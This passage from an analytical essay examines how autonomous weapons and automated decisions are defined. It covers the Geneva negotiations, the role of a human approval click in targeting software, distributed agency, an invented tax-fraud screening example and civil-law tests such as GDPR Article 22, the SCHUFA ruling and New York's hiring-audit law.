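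For an ordinary munition, the new wording gives much the same result as the old one. France and Italy supported the text but still explained it in terms of activation, which the new wording leaves out. France spoke of systems that select and engage a target once triggered or activated, and Italy of systems that need no further human intervention "once activated". The exception for specific targets affects the scope of the class more than the removal of activation does, and it brings back some of the difficulties that a capability-based definition should avoid.

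The main clause concerns what a system can do, but the exception concerns what people did in a particular attack. If the exception applies attack by attack, a Patriot battery leaves the class whenever its crew selects manual mode. If the Chair's emphasis on capability prevails, the battery always belongs to the class. The second reading better suits a legal review before purchase, when there are no attacks to examine. France seems to have preferred something closer to the first reading. Its delegate said the text doesn't cover a system when a human does the targeting instead.

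Brazil found another gap in the exception, which was meant to cover "fire-and-forget" missiles that fly to a chosen target within minutes. It could also cover a drone that circles for hours or days looking for one particular vehicle, which may be parked outside a school by the time the drone finds it. Brazil proposed that the exception should apply only if people also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. Switzerland supported this, and Norway called it promising. The American directive's definitions have the same gap, which its separate limits on time and area are meant to fill.

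### Targeting software and the required click

The phrase "functionally integrated" affects which parts of a decision-support system count as part of the weapon. In the strike version of the drone software, the program that picks the vehicle might run on a server 40 kilometres from the munition and come from a different company. If only the munition counts as the weapon, the weapon receives coordinates and flies to them, which does not look especially autonomous.

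Russia wanted to prevent this result. Its delegate said the text should cover systems whose attack elements are in separate units from auxiliary elements, such as those for target selection or command and control. France also read the text as covering components in different places. On these readings, targeting software can be part of an autonomous weapon if it identifies and selects targets for a linked munition.

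Israel objected that the word "functionally" would make external components count as part of the weapon. Its delegate argued that weapons rely on a great deal of outside information, and that a loose functional connection shouldn't make every source part of the weapon. For instance, a satellite that supplies weather data to the drone helps it fly but doesn't select targets. Israel proposed the narrower phrase "their integral technological components". The United States suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage a target, which Israel was willing to consider. India was concerned about civilian research, because the same image-recognition program might work in a drone and on a farm.

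The American wording gives a workable test. It would exclude the satellite and include the server in the strike version, because the system couldn't select a target without the server. "Functionally integrated" would probably give the same result. A list of coordinates that software produced last month is harder to classify. The software and the munitions arguably work as one system if the list goes straight to the drones, but probably not if a planner copies the list into another program and chooses from it.

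Even on the widest reading, though, linking the software to the munition doesn't make the chain autonomous. The server and the munition may be as closely connected in the approval version as in the strike version, but the munition doesn't launch until the operator clicks. The combined system therefore can't engage a target without human intervention, so the main clause doesn't cover it. A government could also invoke the exception by saying that its personnel determined the specific target, since the operator decides on the attack and approves a particular vehicle.

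One possible reply is that the approval version is already capable of attacking alone if an engineer can remove the click by changing a setting. The Chair's readings don't address such latent capability. Counting it would make the definition much broader, since a software update could remove the operator from many remotely operated weapons. But if it isn't counted, a manufacturer could sell the approval version as decision support and supply the update later.

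The other reply is that someone who approves coordinates without looking hasn't determined anything. The Chair did speak of targets that personnel "have themselves determined", and Israel's delegate described the excluded case as one in which a human "exercises judgment and selects the target". But neither remark sets a minimum amount of time or attention. A regulator applying such a minimum would have to study the operator's behaviour as well as the weapon's capability.

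Under the December draft, states should reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. The measure makes sense for a supervisor who can abort an attack, but it doesn't apply to the operator in the approval version, who faces at least as much temptation to trust the machine.

### Defining weapons by behaviour

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) instead propose a behaviour-based definition for autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that existing frameworks don't separate these weapons from conventional autonomous weapons. The risks they describe include unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weaker human oversight.

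The Geneva text deliberately makes no such separation. Chile stressed that the text isn't restricted to systems that include AI. A drone that matches radar signals against a short stored list and one that recognises vehicles with a neural network may both be capable of attacking alone, but they are likely to fail differently. The first might miss a radar that isn't on its list, while the second might mistake a snow-covered bus for a troop carrier because its training pictures came from a desert.

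Under a behaviour-based definition, regulators would look at that difference and at the tests that would reveal it. Such a definition is harder to apply, because behaviour depends on the surroundings and can change after an update, so a state would need test results before it knew which rules applied. It makes more sense for choosing additional requirements within the Geneva class than for replacing that class. If it covers only a subset of autonomous weapons, and the wider class already excludes systems that need a click, it would still not cover the approval version.

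### The Review Conference

The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The experts had recommended that the conference consider and endorse the agreed elements, including paragraph 25, and decide by consensus how the group would continue. The Chair presented both recommendations at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

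At that meeting, Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Before the conference, Austria, Brazil and five other states formally proposed negotiations.

On 21 November the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The report mentions no endorsement of the elements. Even if the states had endorsed them, the wording would have remained open, because the experts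 had recommended it without prejudice to future discussions.

Paragraph 25 allows states to modify the characterisation and to include or exclude particular types of system. They could still exclude ships' guns or limit how long a weapon may search for a chosen target. They could also decide whether an operator who only clicks to approve a target has determined it, though a state whose forces rely on such approvals could block that change.

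## The case that autonomy is spread along the decision chain

The Geneva text leaves unclear whether an operator who approves coordinates without looking has determined the target. Some researchers think the debate should start before the operator's approval, because earlier steps have already settled most of what the operator can decide. One of them is Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency in warfare as distributed between people and machines.

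### Distributed agency

Bode argues that when people work with AI, agency (the ability to make choices and act) comes out of their interaction, so nobody can understand it by studying the person or the program alone. A commander who reads a ranked list of ten buildings makes a different decision from one who reads forty pages of intelligence reports, but the ranking has no effect until somebody reads it.

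Bode describes distributed agency as a spectrum on which some working practices leave more room for human choice and others leave more to the machine. A system can move along the spectrum without any change to its code. For example, an air-defence crew with ten minutes to study a radar track can ask questions about it, but with only ten seconds the crew can do little except trust the screen.

American and British military planning documents tend to describe people as in charge, with machines taking over the tasks that machines do better. Bode objects that handing over a task also changes the work that remains. For example, an analyst who used to search drone video may now only check what the software has found. This can be harder than it seems, because people are bad at staying alert when they only monitor.

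Bode and Anna Nadibaidze had already applied the idea to targeting and other military decisions in a 2024 Opinio Juris blog post, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*. Distributed agency covers any sharing of choice between people and machines. Diffuse autonomy is narrower because the machine steps must together determine the outcome. If people still decide most of what happens, a pipeline has distributed agency but not diffuse autonomy.

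*Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Opinio Juris, 2024) explains that decision support is not a formal topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, humans make the targeting decisions. Bode (2026) challenges that theory in speaking notes for a UN meeting in Geneva in June. The notes describe "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Bode thinks decision support is the best example of this.

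### How earlier steps settle the outcome

Before software can find anything, somebody has to decide what counts as a match. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly collected phone metadata in Pakistan and scored people on how closely their calls and journeys resembled those of terrorist couriers. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office received a high score, because a reporter's journeys and contacts fitted the pattern. Some people considered this a failure, while others, including the agency, thought the algorithm had worked as designed. Both views are reasonable. Some journalists do travel like couriers, so a category defined by that resemblance will include them however accurately their travel is measured.

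A program that produces scores also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, both correctly and incorrectly. The people who review the flagged cases don't see the ones that scored just below the threshold.

Ranking then determines what people look at. If a list has 300 entries and the staff can examine only 40 before the commander's deadline, they won't consider the 260 ranked lowest, even though nobody has rejected them.

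Other things never reach the list because no sensor recorded them or no database had a field for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that digitised targeting excludes whatever nobody can measure, including insights that might lead an armed force to ask whether it is achieving its goals. Reviewers may not notice these omissions. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) connects this with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of building a story from the information at hand and neglecting what is missing. Reviewers can easily see the targets on a list, but working out an alternative takes effort.

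These effects can build on one another. If software sends surveillance drones to the district that produced most of last month's targets, this month's data will come mainly from that district, and so will the next list of targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues even include logistics software in this "cascading effect", since the position of troops and weapons affects how an army later uses force.

The person at the end chooses within these limits. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Davidovic argues that the officer's omission explains this outcome, not the prosecutor's signature.

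The signature was still necessary, because without it there would have been no charge. Davidovic therefore sets a higher minimum than necessity for human judgement, which must form part of an ordinary explanation of why this outcome happened and not another. Asking only about the last step can miss an earlier step that settled the outcome.

The analogy is persuasive partly because the officer did something wrong. If the officer had passed on all the evidence and the prosecutor had misread it, the prosecutor's mistake would explain the outcome. So the example shows that a filter can determine an outcome, but not how often filters do. It also matters whether the prosecutor could have found the video. Similarly, a commander who has time to order another drone flight is less limited by the list than one who doesn't.

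The argument has another gap, because even if earlier steps settled the outcome, a person may have controlled those steps. People write categories and choose thresholds, and the biggest influence on a target list might be an engineer who set a threshold two years ago. Bode accepts that AI systems carry the choices of the people who design them. Diffuse autonomy also requires the software to settle things that no person settled in advance. A trained classifier does this to some extent, because nobody wrote the rule that gives one case a score of 0.71 and another 0.69.

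Davidovic thinks that agents built on language models would go much further. If a commander asked such an agent which of several trucks was carrying a hostage, the agent would divide the request into smaller goals, choose which sensors to use, decide which of two conflicting readings to trust, and decide whether to consult a human. The commander would choose neither the evidence nor the standard for selecting it. Davidovic limits the claim to certain uses, such as combining intelligence for lethal operations, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have moved toward using such agents. For example, Anduril's Lattice software combines data from thousands of sensors, but Davidovic found no public evidence that a language model runs it.

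### An invented screening pipeline

In an invented, non-military example, a tax office receives 1,000,000 refund claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. A classifier scores every claim and flags those above a threshold. It flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 0.4% of the honest ones. An official looks at each flagged claim and clicks to freeze or release the refund.

The classifier flags 4,000 fraudulent claims (80% of 5,000) and 3,980 honest ones (0.4% of 995,000), for a total of 7,980. Almost half the flags are wrong, despite the 0.4% error rate, because there are 199 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The official rejects 1,194 of the wrong flags (30%) and 80 of the right ones (2%). That leaves 6,706 frozen refunds, of which 2,786 (41.5%) belong to honest taxpayers.

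The reversal rate and the share of cases a human sees both measure the official's part in this. The official rejected 1,274 of 7,980 recommendations, a reversal rate of 16%. Those 7,980 cases were 0.8% of the 1,000,000 claims, and no human saw the rest.

The official rejects almost one recommendation in six, so they don't seem to be a rubber stamp. But they can overrule the classifier only by releasing refunds that it has flagged, so they can't catch a fraud that it has missed. Of the 1,080 fraudulent claims that get through, the classifier misses 1,000, and the official never sees them. Only about one in 992 of the unseen claims is fraudulent. To find ten frauds among them, the official would have to read almost 10,000 claims, which is more than their whole current workload.

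Whoever sets the threshold may have more influence than the official. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the honest ones. The classifier then flags 3,000 fraudulent claims and 995 honest ones. Even if nobody reviewed them, only 24.9% of the frozen refunds would be wrong, compared with 41.5% under the original setting with a reviewer. However, the classifier would miss 1,000 more fraudulent claims. A manager could make this change in an afternoon, and the official might notice only that there were fewer claims to review.

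An activation-based definition leaves all of this out. Under that definition, the pipeline isn't autonomous because it can't freeze a refund until the official clicks. This stays true even if the official gets tired and starts approving everything, and the reversal rate falls from 16% to zero.

| Arrangement | Reversal rate | Refunds frozen | Share wrong | Autonomous by activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
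| No approval step | Not applicable | 7,980 | 49.9% | Yes |
| Official approves everything | 0% | 7,980 | 49.9% | No |
| Official described above | 16% | 6,706 | 41.5% | No |
| Official rejects 16% at random | 16% | About 6,700 | 49.9% | No |

The official who rejects claims at random sees the same share of claims and has the same reversal rate as the careful one, but the frozen refunds are wrong as often as they would be without any review. Neither measure shows whether the reversals are correct, who chose the threshold, or what information the official had on the screen.

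Another weakness of measuring the share of cases a human sees is that a glance counts as much as an hour of study. The tax office could raise the share to 100% by having someone scroll past every claim. A low share also isn't bad in itself, since most honest refunds don't need a human to examine them.

### The click test

The click test adds a one-click approval to a system that acts on its own, then compares the change in the system's classification with the change in its results. If the official approves everything, the office freezes the same 7,980 refunds with or without the click, but the click changes the system's classification from autonomous to decision support. The strike and approval versions of the drone software differ in the same way.

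The more careful official's click changes the result for 1,274 claims, about one in 785. That is a small change in the tax office's output, but 1,194 honest people get their money because of it. The test is therefore strongest against activation-based definitions when the reversal rate is close to zero, and it weakens as reviewers make more useful corrections.

Designers are proposing such approval steps for military agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system for the Brazilian armed forces in which a central program divides a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, which the proposal presents as a way to preserve meaningful human control. Each recommendation must also come with a justification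 that the user can trace to the sources consulted. This is better than a bare click because a commander could spot a weak source, but the justification wouldn't reveal a source that none of the agents had opened.

But the click test also has a weakness, because it compares results on an ordinary day. Suppose a faulty update makes the tax office's classifier flag 40% of honest claims. Without an approval step, the office would freeze 398,000 honest refunds overnight. With one, an official who clicked "freeze" every five seconds without reading would freeze 5,760 claims in an eight-hour day and none after going home, and somebody would probably ask about the backlog.

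Even a mindless approval click limits how fast a system can do harm, and average results don't reflect this. This is a good reason to keep some legal distinction at the approval step, but the protection would disappear if the office added an "approve all" button.

### Human filters and good recommendations

Staff filtered information for commanders long before there were computers. A lieutenant leaves a rumour out of the morning briefing, a colonel reduces six options to three, and the general picks one. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90% of targeting. If filtering by other people meant that the commander hadn't decided, few generals' choices would count as decisions.

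Software may also filter better than a tired staff. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, expect AI to improve command decisions and think Denmark would benefit from using more of it. But they also warn about automation bias and data volumes that overwhelm human oversight.

People who see agency as distributed can accept that filtering is older than software and still point to differences between human and software filters. A general can ask the lieutenant what was left out, and the lieutenant may remember having a doubt. Ten analysts make different mistakes, some of which are exposed when they disagree, whereas one badly chosen threshold affects a million records in the same way. But these are differences of degree, and a badly run staff can be as hard to question as a neural network. The objection does show that influence from earlier steps isn't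 enough to make a system autonomous. Anyone who wants special rules for software filters has to explain what makes them different.

A commander could try to check the software's work, but this takes time, which is often what the software was meant to save. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to decide. But because a single false alarm could lead to nuclear war, people would have to verify the warning, and that could use up the minutes gained.

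Another objection is that the reversal rate may be low because the recommendations are good. Suppose engineers improve the tax office's classifier until it wrongly flags only 40 honest claims instead of 3,980, while the official works exactly as before. Out of 4,040 flags, the official now rejects 12 wrong ones and 80 right ones, so most of the rejections are mistakes. The reversal rate drops from 16% to 2.3%, although the official is no less careful.

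When reviewers rarely overrule software, the software may be good or the reviewers may be inattentive. To tell which, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answers. But accuracy is separate from who determines the outcome, and an excellent classifier that people rarely overrule still determines almost everything. The improved pipeline leaves less to the official and also treats taxpayers better, so regulators shouldn't assume that letting software determine more of the outcome is always more dangerous.

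### A concept that covers everything

If agency is distributed wherever people use software, then almost every modern decision involves distributed agency. An email filter sorts thousands of messages that nobody reads, people rarely overrule it, and it sometimes hides an important message, such as a job offer. By both measures, it could easily be closer to the machine end of the spectrum than the tax office's pipeline. A law that imposed serious duties on every such system would need so many exemptions that, in practice, they would determine which systems had those duties.

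Bode proposes mapping distributed agency before deciding what to regulate. Armed forces would work out where each practice lies on the spectrum and then judge where a tilt towards the machine is acceptable. Bode suggests that such a tilt may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. Blanchard and Bruun similarly suggest that policymakers could look at how the division of tasks between human and machine changes over the targeting cycle. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) reports research on the same problem in civilian supply chains, where companies have to decide both whether an agent is autonomous and at which stages to keep human oversight.

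These answers make the idea useful for studying a pipeline, but they don't provide a legal definition. A spectrum has no built-in dividing line, and Bode doesn't offer a unit for measuring positions on it. In Project Ploughshares' *Q&A*, Nadibaidze acknowledges that the exact role of decision support is not always easy to track, because it can inform decisions indirectly as well as directly. The suggested distinction between processing data and nominating targets is also hard to maintain, because the argument is that data processing affects who ends up on the list.

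A legislature could use the two measures together to cover any system in which humans see fewer than 5% of the cases and reverse fewer than 5% of the recommendations. The email filter would probably be covered, but the tax office, with its reversal rate of 16%, would not. Adding a condition about the seriousness of the decision would exclude the email filter. But a company could still avoid the law by telling its reviewers to reject a few recommendations at random. Any legal test of influence has to deal with this kind of evasion.

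Lawmakers could instead attach duties to particular steps without classifying the whole system. Under Bode's June proposals, for example, users should be able to compare a system's output with other sources and tell those who worked on it earlier when something seems wrong. Armed forces should also keep records that pass knowledge and concerns along the chain of command. An office can record who set a threshold without first deciding whether its pipeline is autonomous. Such duties are light enough to apply widely, but a ban or a licensing scheme still needs a definition of the systems it covers.

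### Finding a responsible person

An approval click, like activation, is a decision that a court can trace to a named person at a specific time. If agency is spread over designers, analysts, managers and software, each person may seem only slightly responsible, and nobody may be liable. Bode acknowledges that international law is built around human accountability and that distributed agency makes that law harder to apply.

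However, the person who clicked may only be a "moral crumple zone," a term Bode borrows from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. It describes someone who takes the blame for a process they had little power over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An official who has a few seconds for each of 7,980 claims could easily end up in that position.

*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (Conn and Bode, 2025) argues that the debate has concentrated on the moment of use and neglected the human decisions made throughout a system's life. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define explicitly who is responsible for what during design, deployment and operation. In the tax office, the manager who approved the threshold might have signed a test report that predicted about 4,000 wrong flags per million claims. Approving the threshold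 is also an identifiable decision, and the manager would then have known more about its overall effect than an official who sees one claim at a time.

This should work better for administrative and civil liability than for criminal law. A prosecutor in a war crimes case must usually prove what the accused knew or intended about a particular attack, and an engineer who set a threshold may never have heard of the building that was hit. Records of earlier decisions would still help explain the attack, even if they didn't lead to a conviction.

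The agents that Davidovic describes are a harder case because if an agent sets its own smaller goals and chooses which sensors to trust, there may be no human decision at the step that mattered most. Davidovic doubts that people could follow such an agent in real time. They would need other AI tools to monitor it, and would then be judging whether those tools worked, not whether a particular truck was a target. Somebody could still be responsible for deploying an agent whose steps nobody can review, but in many cases the decision to deploy it would be the act of activating it.

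## Defining autonomy by influence on the decision: rules from civil law

Cases like that of the official who clicks also arise in lending and hiring. A bank clerk refuses a loan because the applicant's credit score is low, or a recruiter interviews only the people at the top of a ranked list. Several laws now treat such cases according to how far the software's output influenced the decision. The European Union arrived at this approach through a rule that at first looks more like an activation-based definition.

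### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The right has exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. According to the preamble, national laws may authorise automated decisions for purposes such as tackling fraud and tax evasion, so a real tax office like the invented one might be allowed to freeze refunds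 without involving an official.

"Solely" works here much as "without further intervention" does in the Pentagon's directive. If a clerk must approve each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not based solely on automation, even if the clerk approves every one.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide access to the data and delete some that OQ said was wrong. The company disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

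The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on OQ's complaint, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided that December, that it could.

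The judges divided Article 22 into three conditions, which require that there be a decision, that it be based solely on automated processing, and that it have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges therefore read the word broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

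The automation condition was easy to meet, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people and its software produced the scores. To establish the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Since the score played a "determining role" in whether people got credit, the judges held that producing it was itself a decision.

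The judges kept the strict meaning of "solely" by treating an earlier step, in which no human takes part, as the decision. A clerk who signs the refusal therefore acts after the decision has been made. Data protection law doesn't govern attacks, but the same reasoning would reclassify the approval version of the drone software if its operators approve nearly everything, because the software's recommendation would then count as the decision.

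The judges also explained that if a score were only preparation for the bank's decision, two companies could defeat the right to an explanation by dividing the work between them. People who are subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe one, but it generally couldn't give it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

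As a result, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany has a law on credit scores that might count as an authorisation, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how they produce them.

It is less clear how strong the influence has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges took the facts about the influence from the Wiesbaden court's description. They set no percentage. The official in the tax office follows 84% of the classifier's flags, which may not be close enough to "almost all cases". The finding also covered only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but examine the other applicants carefully. The score would then decide the outcome for some people and only inform it for others.

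The rule is also awkward for SCHUFA, which may not know how a bank uses its scores. The same calculation could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows the scores blindly, but not when it sends it to one that reads payslips first.

### Material influence, substantial replacement

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some systems from its stricter rules based partly on how much they influence decisions. It lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, including credit scoring and screening job applicants. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if it is intended only for a preparatory task, such as translating documents before somebody assesses them.

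The exemption sounds like SCHUFA's own defence, but it is never available to a system that profiles people, so a credit score can't use it. For other systems, the provider makes the first assessment and must document it. The test is what the system is *intended* to do, so the objection to design intent in the Geneva talks applies here too.

California started with a broad test and later narrowed it. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, for instance by generating a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. In a comment to the agency, one commenter objected that it had power to regulate only automated decisions and was now trying to regulate human ones.

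California's final rules cover technology that serves to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Even with the word "substantially", the phrase means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* likewise notes that decisions with "human involvement" fall outside the definition. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California's definition therefore still depends on whether a human intervenes, but it sets a minimum for what counts as intervention, which neither the Pentagon nor the Geneva text does.

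Colorado has gone further towards a test based on influence. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in them, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026, and warns that a legal challenge by x.AI might delay the new law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's new law and California's rules.

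The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to software that people use to "materially influence" decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. The software's output must be more than a negligible factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, whether by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise altering how somebody decides. The definition doesn't depend on whether a human signs the final decision.

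The law excludes calculators, spam filters and fraud prevention, so it probably wouldn't cover the tax office. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, but this exclusion is more doubtful. A language model that reduces a forty-page application to one paragraph may omit the sentence that would have changed the reviewer's mind, as the police officer in Davidovic's example left out the video. A tool loses the exclusion if it adds a score or a recommendation, but an omission can influence a decision without either.

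New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

One way to compare these laws is to apply them to a hypothetical recruiter who receives a ranking of 200 job applicants, reads the CVs of the top ten and hires the person ranked first.

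| Rule | Test | The 190 whose CVs nobody read | The nine whom the recruiter read about and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Probably covered | Covered if the ranking played a determining role |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Material influence, with profiling always high-risk | Covered as profiling | Covered as profiling |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | More than a negligible factor, and affects the outcome | Covered | Probably covered |
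| California, from January 2027 | No human involvement | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter analysed the CVs and was free to choose |
| New York City | Sole, heaviest or overriding criterion | Probably covered | Covered if the ranking outweighed everything else |

The tests give largely the same result for the 190, because software alone removed them from consideration. They give different results for the nine, and most of those results depend on what the recruiter was thinking.

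The laws also differ in what they require once a decision is covered. Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies. Colorado requires a notice, an explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against the person, a chance to correct the data, and a human review where that is commercially reasonable, but it gives no right to opt out. California does give that right, though businesses can avoid the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). A vague test does less damage when a mistaken classification leads a company to send one unnecessary notice than when it makes the product illegal.

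### Who posted an audit in New York

Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for people to study its results. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in October and November 2023. The researchers began with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added some large internship providers and firms already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. After an hour's training, the students searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages and saving whatever looked relevant. The researchers checked the results and asked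 employers to correct mistakes.

The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, the law was only a few months old, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send after somebody applies. Even so, a rate of about 5% is low for software described in surveys as widespread.

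The numbers don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Where the researchers found no audit, the employer may use no such tool, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, may have commissioned one and kept it private, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. Employers make that last judgement themselves, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it. The researchers call the result "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that failed to, because nobody outside knew how many the law covered.

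The replies from employers support the same conclusion. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer, which the students found in their searches, had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

These employers weren't necessarily being evasive. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties if one gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and the other gives it 40%. Lawyers advise clients accordingly. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role, and describes state bills meant to change that. Applicants can't check how much weight a manager gave a score.

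The published audits had suspiciously good results. A rule of thumb in US discrimination law compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Metaxa (2025) reports a broader search that found 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024.

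The law's definition also doesn't match its remedy. Whether the law covers a tool depends on the tool's role in the employer's whole process, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine that process or just the tool. An audit of the tool alone would not show its influence on the employer's decisions, which is the reason the law covers it.

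The city could in principle have investigated what the students couldn't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the responsible department's enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

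Some of this is ordinary administrative failure, such as misrouted hotline calls, which could happen under any definition and is weak evidence about influence as a test. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those would help with the deeper problem, which is that the department can't identify companies that wrongly think they aren't covered by reading the postings of companies that admit they are.

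### Proving influence

Despite this record, there is a good argument for an influence-based definition. OQ needed to know why the score was low, whether or not a clerk at the bank pressed a button. Under a law that depended on the button, OQ could not have obtained that information. An influence-based definition also blocks the easiest form of evasion, adding a token approval step, because approval changes a system's classification only if the person approving changes some outcomes. A company that wants to escape the rules then has a reason to give its reviewers time and evidence.

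A definition based on influence can also be limited in scope, though critics of distributed agency fear it would cover everything. Colorado's law applies only to certain kinds of decision and exempts a list of trivial tools. The email filter that hides a job offer is exempt because the law exempts spam filters, so nobody has to measure the filter's influence.

In the remaining cases somebody has to measure influence, and this is the main weakness. Influence is the difference between what the reviewer decided and what they would have decided without the output, and nobody can observe the second of these directly. The reversal rate is a poor substitute because it can be the same whether the influence is large or small. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 95% of applicants with low scores, so the reversal rate is 5%. The bank then hides the score from a random group of officers and gives them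 similar files. If these officers refuse 60%, at least 35 in every 100 such applicants are being refused because of the score. If they refuse 93%, the score may be changing very little, because officers can see from the files alone that most of these applicants can't repay.

Only the bank can run this experiment, because it holds the files, employs the officers and decides who sees the score. It may not want to know the result. A regulator could demand the bank's records, but ordinary records contain only decisions that officers made when they could see the score.

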